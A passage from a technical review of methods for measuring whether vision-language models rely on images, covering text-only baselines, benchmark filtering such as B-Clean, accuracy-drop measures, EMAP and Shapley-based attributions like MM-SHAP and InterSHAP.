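In several other results from 2026, scores without images are much lower than those on the medical and university benchmarks. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images and questions from 21 public benchmarks. Six models with downloadable weights scored between 40% and 69% with the images and between 5% and 9% without them. The models wrote their own answers and another model graded them, so chance accuracy is probably close to zero.

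In *HumanVQA* (2026), Kang, Wang and colleagues tested 20 models on 960 questions from ten benchmarks, with each question reduced to two options. Without images, the models' accuracy ranged from 49% to 60%, where chance was 50%. The best model scored 93.5% with images. If that model only guessed when the images were removed, it would still keep more than half of its score, although the ratio corrected for chance would be zero.

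By contrast, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found in *MMGist* that many older questions need no image. They gave five models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and collected eight answers per question from each model. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro.

The last column of the table gives the formula's estimate of k, the share of questions that a model can answer from the text without guessing.

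| Questions | Models | Chance (%) | Without images (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions in Singla and colleagues | Six, up to 11 billion parameters | Near 0 | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| MME | Seven | 50 | 50–56 | 0–12 |
| POPE | Seven | 50 | 50–57 | 0–14 |
| HumanVQA | Twenty | 50 | 49–60 | 0–20 |
| NEJM questions that need the image | GPT-5 | 20 | 37.7 | 22 |
| A-OKVQA | Seven | 25 | 38–51 | 17–35 |
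| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 25 | 47.9 | 31 |
| MMMU | Average of five | About 25 | 51.2 | 35 |
| AI2D | Average of five | 25 | 66.7 | 56 |

How to interpret a score without images depends on the chance level. Lan, Walter and colleagues describe their image-absent scores on POPE, MME and A-OKVQA as all near chance. This is true of POPE and MME, which have yes/no questions, but A-OKVQA has four options, so a score of 51% is about twice chance. A score is hard to interpret when the chance level is unknown. In *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of expert knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 45.2% with images and 20.4% without. If every question had five options, the second score would be no better than guessing. If the model had to write its own answers, it would have answered a fifth of the questions correctly from the text alone.

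Much of the variation comes from what the questions are about. Someone who knows biology can often answer a question about a food web without the diagram, but nobody can tell whether a particular photograph contains a dog without seeing it. Medical questions often include a written case history, and a doctor could sometimes make the diagnosis from that alone. The effect can differ even between two medical journals. In the study by Gu and colleagues, removing the images lowered GPT-5's score by 13.3 points on the NEJM questions but only 3.7 on those from *JAMA*.

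A question's wording can also limit the possible answers. A surgical instrument usually has only a few uses, so naming it in a question about what it is doing makes the answer much easier to guess. *SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the images barely affected performance on questions about what a named instrument was doing or acting on.

Accuracy without the image can also depend on the size of the language model. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision. On MMMU, where knowledge helps, switching to a larger language model raised accuracy more than adding the images did. On VSI-Bench's spatial questions about videos, where knowledge doesn't help, a larger language model made almost no difference without the video. Singla and colleagues ran their image-absent test only on fairly small models, so larger ones might score above 9% on the same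 questions.

### Filtering out questions that need no image

One response to these results is to discard the questions that models can answer without images. According to Brown and colleagues, MMStar (2024) excluded candidate questions that language models answered correctly without the image, then selected the final set by hand. MMMU-Pro also began by removing the MMMU questions that text-only models got right.

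Such filters become outdated. GPT-5.1 still answered almost half of MMMU-Pro's questions without images, probably because it contains more knowledge than the models used for filtering. Some of the questions may also have been in its training data, since the benchmark is public.

#### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which repeats the filtering for whichever models are being compared.

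1. Run every model on the benchmark without images, using the unchanged prompt.
2. Remove every question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training data, and remove the questions it gets right too.
4. Run the models with images on the questions that remain.

They applied this procedure, without the optional step, to three models and three benchmarks. Each arrow shows the change in accuracy with images.

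| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

The MMMU-Pro results are good evidence that these models use images. None of the three had answered any of the 428 remaining questions correctly without the image, but each answered about two thirds or more of them correctly with it.

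Asadi and colleagues also note that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places on both, but only one or two points separated them after cleaning. With about 400 or 500 questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

#### How many questions B-Clean removes by luck

B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but many of those questions may have needed the image. If every question in a four-option benchmark were impossible to answer without its image, and three models guessed independently, all three would be wrong on an average of 42% of the questions (0.75³). B-Clean would remove the other 58%. With five options, it would remove 49%.

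This gets worse as more models are compared. With ten models guessing among four options, only 6% of the questions would remain.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of t, the share of MMMU-Pro questions that can be answered from the text. If the three models guess independently on the rest, B-Clean should keep (1 − t) × 0.42 of the questions. It kept 24.7%, so t would be about 41%. Real models often choose the same wrong option, so they remove fewer questions by luck than independent guessers would. If the three always made the same guess, t would be about 67%. The true share is probably between these two estimates, both of which are below the 75% that B-Clean removed.

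Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their high removal rates do not necessarily mean a benchmark is poor. They also advise against treating the new scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that were not used in the cleaning.

#### Why a score can fall below chance

GPT-5.1's 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. With 240 questions, random guessing would score this low about once in 20 runs, so chance could explain the result. But the way B-Clean selects questions also lowers the score.

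GPT-5.1 had answered every one of these 240 questions incorrectly without the image. If the image does not help it, the model will often choose the same option again, and that option is certain to be wrong. Suppose it finds the answer in the image for 10% of the questions. For the other 90%, suppose it repeats its earlier answer seven times out of ten and otherwise guesses at random. Its expected score is

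0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.154

These numbers are invented, and other combinations would also give 15.4%. They show that a model can score below 20% even if it gets some answers from the images. Running the models again without images on the remaining questions would therefore give a better baseline for a cleaned benchmark than the usual chance level.

Cleaning may also raise the share of faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, a good model is unlikely to choose it with or without the image, so cleaning tends to keep the question. Yuan and colleagues examined 695 questions that none of 12 models had answered correctly with images, and found that 27.8% were defective.

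#### Filters that remove less by luck

Yuan and colleagues used a stricter rule for removing questions. They had five models answer each question eight times without the image, and removed the question only if more than 50% of the 40 answers were correct, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 9,465 of the 23,250 questions, or 40.7%.

If all 40 answers were independent guesses among four options, fewer than one question in a thousand would pass the 50% mark by luck. But a model may repeat the same guess eight times. If every model did this, there would be only five independent guesses, and at least three of them would be right for about 10% of questions, which is still far below B-Clean's 58%.

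Yuan and colleagues then removed questions that were too easy or faulty, which left 7,262. The 27 models scored an average of 20 points lower on these than on the full set, so the questions that needed no image had inflated the scores. The models' ranking was almost the same on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

Filters based on what models already know can miss learnable patterns. Cross-validation found such patterns in VSI-Bench, whose questions come from templates. Brown and colleagues found that "2" was the right answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions. In CV-Bench, which tests vision with questions about photographs, books were the closer of two objects in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mentioned them, while a bookcase was the closer object in none of the 42 that mentioned one.

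Models can learn such patterns by training on similar questions. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its accuracy on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so the model could have made almost all of this gain without learning anything about the videos.

To reduce these patterns, they wrote filters for each type of question, such as one that removes an object whose size is close to the average for its category. The filters removed 54% of VSI-Bench. Any filter changes a benchmark, so they also removed the same number of questions at random for comparison. The table shows the results for the fine-tuned model.

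| | With video (%) | Without video (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| After the filters | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| After random removal | – | – | 12.4 |

The filters widened the difference but random removal did not, so the improvement came from which questions the filters removed. The improvement was large only for this model and one other, the two that had scored highest without the videos. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

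Brown and colleagues then used an automatic version on MMMU, ranking questions by how much training on the rest of the benchmark helped a text-only model answer them. Removing the top 100 questions increased LLaVA-OneVision-7B's difference from 6.7 to 7.5 points. When they removed 100 random questions instead, the difference ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points across 1,000 trials, so the filter did no better than chance. Correct text-only answers on MMMU seem to come mostly from general knowledge, which this kind of filter is not designed to find.

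## What a drop in accuracy does and does not show

The usual measure of how much a model relies on the image is the accuracy it loses when the image is gone:

V = accuracy with image and text − accuracy with text alone

On MMMU-Pro, for example, GPT-5.1's V is 76.0 − 47.9, or about 28 points. Asadi and colleagues recommend reporting this difference instead of accuracy alone.

V equals the share of questions that a model answers correctly only with the image, minus the share it answers correctly only without the image. Questions that it gets right both times or wrong both times add nothing to V, whether or not the model used the image.

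The gains and losses behind a small V can both be large. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 medical questions, once with the real images and once with the patches of each image shuffled. Accuracy fell by about 13 points, from 56.5% to 43.8%. But the model got 14% of the questions right only with the shuffled image, so it got about 27% right only with the real one. Together these changes affected about 41% of the questions, about three times the net drop, though some were probably lucky guesses.

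### Four cases in which V misleads

These examples are invented.

| What happens | With the image | Without it | Effect on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads a photograph of six zebras. It answers "five", and "two" when the image is gone. | Wrong | Wrong | None, although it used the image |
| The model answers "yellow" for a yellow banana, with or without the photograph. | Right | Right | None, whether or not it used the image |
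| The model rejects "a cat on a sofa" for a photograph of a dog. It also answers "no match" when the image is gone. | Right | Right | None, although it used the image |
| The model answers "yellow" for a yellow banana, but "grey" when a grey blank replaces the photograph. | Right | Wrong | V rises, although the text was enough |

#### Misread images

Parcalabescu and Frank point out that V works well when a model is accurate but not when its answers are wrong. A model that uses the image badly can score zero, just as a model that ignores it would.

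V can be negative. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether one object was in front of or behind another. The model answered 31.4% of the 153 questions correctly with the photograph and 45.1% with a blank grey image. Guessing would give 50%. V is therefore about −14 points, but the model clearly used the photographs, because its accuracy with them was far below chance. Liao and colleagues conclude that it detects a real depth cue but interprets it backwards.

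Counting how often the answer changes, right or wrong, would detect some of this use, but it can disagree with V about which model relies more on the image. Zafar and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, called CORAL, to change its answer when a similar image with a different right answer replaced the original. Measured against shuffled images, V was 12.8 points for the original model and 16.5 for CORAL, a difference that could be due to chance. But CORAL kept the same answer after shuffling for 70% of the questions, compared with 52% for the original model. The original model's answers may be less stable and change for reasons unrelated to what the image shows.

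#### Questions that the text can answer

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so V, the drop in accuracy when the image is removed, cannot exceed 100% minus the text-only accuracy. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) compares images that contradict common sense with ordinary ones. On questions about the ordinary images, models averaged more than 95% without being shown them, so even perfect accuracy with the images would raise that average by less than five points.

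A model may still use an image that it does not need. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested this by disabling attention heads, the components of a network that pass information between parts of the input. It selected 20 heads in each model that pushed the output towards the answer shown in the image. Disabling them changed the model's preference for that answer about as much when the text suggested the same answer as when it suggested a different one. The image therefore contributed to answers that the models could have given without it.

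Information theory has a precise description of what V leaves out. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) divides the information that the two inputs carry about the output into four parts: R, which both supply; U_V, which only the image supplies; U_L, which only the text supplies; and S, which is available only from the two together. The information that the image adds once the text is known is

I(image; output | text) = U_V + S

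R is missing because the text already supplies it. V measures accuracy rather than information, but it has the same blind spot.

#### Foils that the model rejects either way

Parcalabescu and Frank also object to using V when the task is to judge whether an image and a caption match. A model that correctly rejects a foil is likely to reject it again after the image is removed, since a missing image does not match the caption either. They conclude that deletion tests cannot measure reliance on the image on these tasks, including VALSE.

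This objection is sound when V is used for a single foil or a set that contains only foils, but it does not apply to a balanced set. On equal numbers of true captions and foils, a model that reads images perfectly would fall from 100% to 50% accuracy if it answered "no match" to everything once the images were removed.

| | With images (%) | Without images (%) | V (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True captions | 100 | 0 | 100 |
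| Foils | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 |

If the wording gives no clue to the right answer, any model's expected accuracy without images is 50%, so V can be at most 50 points. POPE's yes/no questions are similar, and every model that Lan, Walter and colleagues tested fell to near chance on them without the images. Even then, V cannot show which individual foils a model rejected because of what it found in the image.

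#### Replacements that confuse the model

A blank image is unlike the photographs a model trained on, so the unfamiliar input may cause part of the drop in accuracy. The choice of replacement image can also change which model appears to rely most on images, as Zafar and colleagues found when they tested four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 400 questions.

| Version | Accuracy with real images (%) | V with a blank image | V with a shuffled image | V with no image |
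|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Trained on medical questions without images | 56.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Trained on medical questions with images | 58.8 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| CORAL | 63.3 | 12.3 | 16.5 | 12.5 |

When the test uses blank images, all four seem to rely on the image about equally. When it uses no image, the original model's V is more than five times that of the version trained on questions with images. The original model may refuse to answer more often when it receives no image, as GPT-4o did on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

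An unrelated image can lower accuracy much more than a missing one, because it misleads a model that relies on it. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), GPT-4o scored 70.3% on a task about possessive words with no image, 63.3% with an empty image and 26.6% with an unrelated one. V would therefore be almost 44 points higher if measured against unrelated images than against no image. That gap is good evidence that GPT-4o used the unrelated images, but not that the right images improved its accuracy by an extra 44 points.

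In other cases the replacement matters little. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that adding a blank image, or other input without content, mostly left accuracy close to the text-only score. In some settings, adding such input lowered both accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right).

The best safeguard is to try several replacements and check whether the results agree. Liao and colleagues did this for three kinds of question about where objects are. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two possible answers, so chance is 50%.

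| | Right photograph (%) | Grey (%) | Black (%) | Noise (%) | Shuffled patches (%) | Wrong photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.6 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 54.1 | 50.7 |
| Above or below | 69.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 66.5 | 60.5 | 68.6 |
| In front or behind | 31.6 | 46.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 48.9 | 45.7 |

The wrong photograph is as realistic as the right one, so the drop in accuracy for left and right cannot be due to the strangeness of a blank image. For above and below, the model seems to rely on its language prior, since four of the five replacements changed its score by less than four points. Shuffling the image patches lowered its score by nine points, however, so a tester who used only that replacement might have concluded that the model needed the photograph.

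### What V can answer

V can be read as an answer to four different questions. One is whether a benchmark can be solved without its images. The best evidence is the highest score any system reaches from the text alone, including systems trained to do so, such as the text-only model that beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions. Even if V is large for one model, another might solve the benchmark without the images.

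V measures whether a particular model needs the image, provided the replacement is suitable, but the result applies only to the kind of question tested. Ahmed and colleagues found that images added from 1.2 to 77.3 points of accuracy across ten domains. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that, without images, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on one set of ordinary questions but scored zero when it had to find a named point in a plot and read its coordinate.

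V cannot show whether the model used the image for one particular answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that this cannot be observed directly from the output, and compares the replies with and without the image instead. That comparison would still fail for the yellow banana, because the two replies would be the same whether or not the model used the photograph.

V also does not show whether a model learned its skill from images. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems by rewarding correct answers. One version received the diagrams during training and another received only the text. The last column is calculated from their results.

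| | With diagrams (%) | Without diagrams (%) | V (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.5 | 6.8 | 10.7 |
| Trained with diagrams | 41.3 | 10.4 | 30.9 |
| Trained without diagrams | 31.2 | 11.2 | 20.0 |

V almost doubled for the version trained without diagrams. That version had probably become better at reasoning about geometry, which helped it make more use of the diagrams in the test. Clearer formatting cannot fully explain the rise, because the version made a similar share of the gain on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer. A rise in V after training is therefore weak evidence that the training taught a model to read images.

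### Does LXMERT rely more on text or on images?

Two studies from 2021 seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether vision-language models rely more on text or on images. LXMERT was the only model that both studies tested.

#### Swapping images and questions

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, replaced each image with one from a randomly chosen test item and measured the drop in accuracy. They then did the same with the questions. The perceptual score is this drop divided by a normalising factor:

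perceptual score = (accuracy − accuracy after swapping) / Z

Z can be the model's own accuracy, which helps when comparing a strong model with a weak one. It can also be 100% minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which helps when comparing tasks of different difficulty.

On VQA v2, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 68.97% to 36.46% with swapped images and to 27.41% with swapped questions. Always giving the most common answer scored 31.42%, so the second version of Z is 100 minus 31.42, or 68.58 points. Dividing each drop by Z gives perceptual scores of 47% for images and 61% for questions. Gat and colleagues concluded that the models they tested mostly relied more on the question than on the image.

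The size of this difference depends heavily on the type of question.

| Questions | LXMERT's accuracy (%) | Drop with swapped images (points) | Drop with swapped questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 85.30 | 20.72 | 21.46 |
| Number | 52.73 | 38.18 | 39.69 |
| Other | 60.86 | 44.05 | 57.39 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the "other" questions. The kind of answer that is acceptable depends on the question and rarely on the image. If "What color is the bus?" becomes "What is the man holding?", the model will name an object and almost certainly won't answer "red".

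Gat and colleagues also reported that newer, more accurate models tended to rely less on images. Their results for VQA v2 don't fit this well, since LXMERT had both the highest accuracy and the largest drop with swapped images. The pattern is clearer on VQA-CP, where the most accurate model, CSS, scored 83.11% on yes/no questions and 82.52% after they swapped the images. CSS trains on extra altered examples, which changed the balance of "yes" and "no" in its training data. When Gat and colleagues trained an older model, LMH, with the same changed answers but the original images and questions, its accuracy rose from 52.23% to 57.54%, almost equal to CSS's 57.89%, which showed that the improvement had come from a more useful prior.

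One weakness of random swaps is that some replacement images come from items with the same right answer and others from items with a different one. *SHAPE* (2022) argues that these two kinds of swap have opposite effects on the score, which can partly cancel out.

#### Hiding words and parts of images

In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) used captioned photographs instead of questions. They hid the words for an object, such as "girl", and had the model predict them from the rest of the caption and the image. They then repeated the test without the image, replacing its features with average values. In the reverse test, they hid a region of the image and had the model predict what kind of object was there, with and without the caption.

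Removing the image increased the loss on word predictions by up to 25%. Removing the caption increased the loss on object predictions by only 1% to 10%, and LXMERT was the least affected of the five models. Loss is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, so it is not the same as accuracy. Frank and colleagues concluded that the models used vision to help with language much more than the reverse.

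The training labels may explain the asymmetry. The models learned to predict object names supplied by an automatic detector. Where a comparison was possible, the detector's first choice matched the noun in the human caption only 38% of the time, so the labels were often wrong and the caption was little help in predicting them. LXMERT also has five layers that process only the image, which may let it identify a hidden object without the caption.

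#### How far the tasks explain the disagreement

The two studies measured different things, although Parcalabescu and Anette Frank treat the findings as contradictory. Gat and colleagues compared how much the image and the question each contribute to the same answer. Stella Frank and colleagues compared how much the image helps a model predict words with how much the words help it predict objects. They never removed the rest of the caption while the model was predicting a word, so their result does not show that the image matters more than the text for any single prediction.

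Both findings can therefore be true of LXMERT, and the difference in tasks is enough to explain most of the disagreement. The studies also used different versions of the model. Gat and colleagues tested one trained to answer questions, while Frank and colleagues tested one trained on web captions.

The drop in accuracy also depends on how an input is removed. When Parcalabescu and Frank deleted LXMERT's inputs on VQA instead of swapping them, its accuracy fell to 31% without the image and 8% without the question. Swapping the question lowered accuracy much less, probably because many random questions have the same answer, such as "yes". Parcalabescu and Frank think these drops reveal more about the task than about the model. They side with Frank and colleagues because, by their own measure, which does not use accuracy, LXMERT relied more on the image than on the text in VALSE, though it relied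 on the two almost equally in VQA.

### EMAP: removing only the interaction

A model can use both the image and the text without using either to interpret the other. When judging whether a social media post is cheerful, for example, it might add one score for a smiling face to another for the word "great". Deleting the image would lower its accuracy, so V would be positive, even though the image never changed how the model interpreted the text.

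Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, introduced a method called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection) to detect this. It keeps what each input contributes separately and removes only the interaction between them. Let f(t, v) be the model's score for an answer given text t and image v. EMAP runs the model on every text in the test set with every image, then calculates a new score for each item:

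new score = average of f for this text with all images + average of f for this image with all texts − average of f over all pairs

Hessel and Lee proved that these are the closest scores to the model's own, by squared error, that any sum of a text term and an image term can produce. If accuracy stays the same with the new scores, the model's accuracy on that test does not depend on interactions between text and image.

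In this invented example, a model answers "yes" when its score is above zero.

| | Dog photograph | Cat photograph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a dog?" | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| "Is there a cat?" | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original model gets all four right. The new scores are 1 for both dog items and −1 for both cat items, so the answers become "yes" to every dog question and "no" to every cat question, and accuracy falls to 50%. This agrees with the proof that a model whose score is such a sum cannot pass any Winoground item.

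LXMERT's accuracy also fell sharply on two sets of questions about images that were designed to require both inputs. It dropped from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA v2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. The lower scores were still above the 23.4% and 18.1% achieved by always giving the same answer, so the separate contributions of the text and the image were still useful.

Hessel and Lee then tested seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. Removing the interactions made almost no difference on six of them. On the seventh, which was about how a tweet's text and image are related, it lowered the score by 2.4 points. On one of the six, a sentiment task, a model capable of using interactions scored 80.9%, compared with 76.1% for a simple additive model. With its interactions removed by EMAP, the better model still scored 80.7%. Its lead, which researchers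 would normally credit to interactions, apparently came from learning better separate scores for the text and the image.

These results describe the models and data tested, and a better model might benefit from interactions these models missed. EMAP also needs a score for each possible answer, which is easy to get from a classifier but harder from a model that writes free text. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of items, so 500 items require 250,000. For large datasets, Hessel and Lee recommend repeating the calculation on random samples.

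Newer models can also score well without combining their inputs much. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) studied 23 question-answering benchmarks and found that models often did well by using the text and the image independently. Many benchmarks designed to prevent answers from the text alone had made it easier to answer from the image alone. A model can have a large V on such a benchmark while making little use of the question.

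## Measuring the image's contribution without using accuracy

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed MM-SHAP as an alternative to accuracy differences. A researcher hides parts of the image and the text, records how much the model's output changes, and calculates how much of the change is due to each of the two. The result doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so the image can account for a large share of the change even when the model misreads it.

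### How MM-SHAP works

MM-SHAP uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payout among players who cooperate in a game. Here, the players are the text tokens and image patches, and the payout is the model's output, such as the probability that a caption matches the image.

1. Divide the image into about as many patches as there are text tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank mostly used 16.
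2. Choose a set S of players to keep. Replace every other text token with a mask token, set the pixels of every other patch to zero, and run the model. Call the output val(S).
3. Repeat this for many sets, then calculate each player's Shapley value φ_j, the average change in the output when player j joins the players already present.
4. Add up the absolute Shapley values of the text tokens (Φ_T) and of the patches (Φ_I). The textual share is Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I), and the rest is the visual share.

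With n players, the Shapley value is

φ_j = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not include j, and |S| is the number of players in S. Each weight is the probability that exactly the players in S join before j when players join one at a time and every order is equally likely. The formula printed in *MM-SHAP* omits a factor of 1/n, so every value is n times too large, but this error cancels in the textual share.

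Here are two invented cases with one text token and one image patch.

| | Neither | Text only | Image only | Both | Text's value | Image's value | Textual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 87.5% |
| Case 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |

In case 1, the text raises the output by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.4 if it is added after the image, so its value is the average, 0.35. The image raises the output by 0 if it is added first and by 0.1 if it is added after the text, so its value is 0.05. The two values add up to 0.4, the full difference in output between hiding both inputs and showing both. In case 2, neither input has any effect without the other, so each gets half of the 0.4, or 0.2.

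A real caption and image together have about 40 players, which can form about a trillion sets. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore estimated the values from a random sample of 2n + 1 sets, where n is the number of players. This takes about 81 runs of the model for each item.

### Results for LXMERT, CLIP and ALBEF

The table shows average textual shares. The VALSE column is for true captions, and the other two are for COCO photographs paired with either the right caption or a random one.

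| Model | VALSE (%) | COCO, right caption (%) | COCO, random caption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 41.9 | 35.5 | 62.8 |
| CLIP | 50.7 | 50.3 | 52.9 |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned for retrieval on COCO | 60.9 | 63.4 | 54.3 |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned for retrieval on Flickr30K | 60.6 | 61.1 | 56.6 |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned to locate objects | 56.0 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned to answer questions | 62.4 | 64.1 | 62.8 |

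On VALSE, LXMERT relied more on the image, CLIP relied on the image and text about equally, and every version of ALBEF relied more on the text. Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that models can collapse towards either input, contrary to the widespread assumption that collapse always favours the same one.

Whether a model relies more on the image or the text also depends on the input. LXMERT's textual share rose from 35.5% with the correct captions to 62.8% with random ones, so it relied more on the image in the first case and more on the text in the second. LXMERT therefore relies more on images only for particular tasks and captions.

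The textual share changed much less when only accuracy changed. LXMERT's ranking accuracy fell from 69.2% on VALSE's counting items with small numbers to 42.6% on the adversarial ones, while its textual share went from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank take this as evidence that the measure is independent of correctness. This is reasonable, since a model that favours small numbers can process both tests in the same way and still do badly on the adversarial one. LXMERT's share did change with random captions, so it is unlikely that the measure hardly responds to anything.

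Across individual VALSE items, the correlation between a correct answer and the textual share was usually about 0.02, so the two measure different things. This does not guarantee that the textual share measures how well a model uses the image.

### What a single share leaves out

#### Interaction

Shapley values split any interaction between two players evenly. When the players are one text token and one image patch, the token's Shapley value minus the patch's equals the model's output with only the token minus its output with only the patch. The output with both present therefore does not affect which Shapley value is larger.

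A 50% textual share can describe a model that needs both inputs together, as in case 2, or one that adds a separate effect from each. Suppose a third model's outputs are 0.5 with neither input, 0.7 with either one and 0.9 with both. Each input adds 0.2 whether or not the other is present, so the textual share is again 50%, but a model that only adds separate effects cannot pass any Winoground item. CLIP's balance on VALSE is therefore weak evidence that it combines the inputs well. Parcalabescu and Frank expected the balance because CLIP keeps the image and text separate until the last step.

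Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, introduced InterSHAP, which measures the interaction separately. It treats each whole input as one player, so the number of patches no longer matters. For two inputs, the interaction is

val(both) − val(text) − val(image) + val(neither)

Subtracting half of the interaction from each input's Shapley value leaves that input's separate effect. InterSHAP is the absolute value of the interaction divided by the sum of the absolute values of the interaction and the separate effects.

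| | Text's separate effect | Image's separate effect | Interaction | Textual share | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 87.5% | 25% |
| Case 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 50% | 100% |
| Third model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

InterSHAP can understate how much a model combines its inputs when researchers use it on a whole dataset. *MSCR* (2026) uses it to evaluate a training method, with a formula that averages each interaction over all items before taking the absolute value. If the interaction raises the output on some items and lowers it on others, the average can be close to zero even though the model combines the inputs on every item.

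Reported InterSHAP values can be very small. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that its training method raised InterSHAP from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a dataset about humour in recorded talks, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on MIMIC, a collection of hospital data. The paper calls this strong evidence of richer interactions between the inputs, but the percentage can also rise because the inputs' separate effects shrink.

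#### Direction and size

Parcalabescu and Frank use absolute values because they want to know whether a token matters, whichever way it pushes the output. An image that pushes a model towards the wrong answer therefore counts as much as one that pushes it towards the right answer. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) criticises MM-SHAP for discarding direction and interaction, and for being sensitive to masking.

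*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) keeps the sign and calculates an interaction for every pair of a text token and an image patch. A positive value means that the token and patch together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects. The paper also divides the sum of the positive interactions by the sum of the absolute values of all interactions. This share was 57% for the true caption and 47% for a foil in one COCO example, and 60% and 50% in one Flickr30K example.

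Wang and Wang chose these examples as representative, but their other examples show that a higher positive share does not mean a better answer. A model correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?" with a positive share of 41%. When asked for the colour of the top of a bottle, the model wrongly answered "orange" instead of "white" with a positive share of 62%, and the strongest interactions involved colourful objects elsewhere in the refrigerator.

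The share also doesn't show how much the output changed in total. If every change in case 1 were a thousandth as large, the textual share would still be 87.5%. For example, the version of ALBEF fine-tuned to answer questions rejected every true caption and every foil in VALSE, so neither input changed its decision, but its textual share was still 62.4%. Researchers should therefore report Φ_T and Φ_I as well as the share.

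#### Masking, patches and sampling

A caption full of mask tokens and a photograph full of black squares are unlike ordinary inputs, so some of the change in output may come from the strange input rather than the missing information. Blank images in deletion tests have the same problem. The same masking may also disturb LXMERT and CLIP differently, because only LXMERT was trained to predict masked words.

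*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) replaces the masks with counterfactual versions of the image and text. The method starts with both altered, restores the original image, the original text or both, and records the signed effects of the image, the text and their interaction. This avoids black squares, but the results depend on how the method searches for the altered versions. Pairing an original image with altered text can also be unnatural.

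The number of patches can also change the textual share. Suppose the left half of an image raises the output by 0.2, the right half lowers it by 0.2, and the text raises it by 0.2, with no interactions. If the whole image is one patch, its effects cancel and the textual share is 100%. If each half is a patch, the image's absolute values add up to 0.4 and the textual share falls to 33%. Matching the number of patches to the number of text tokens makes the comparison more even, but the result still depends on that choice.

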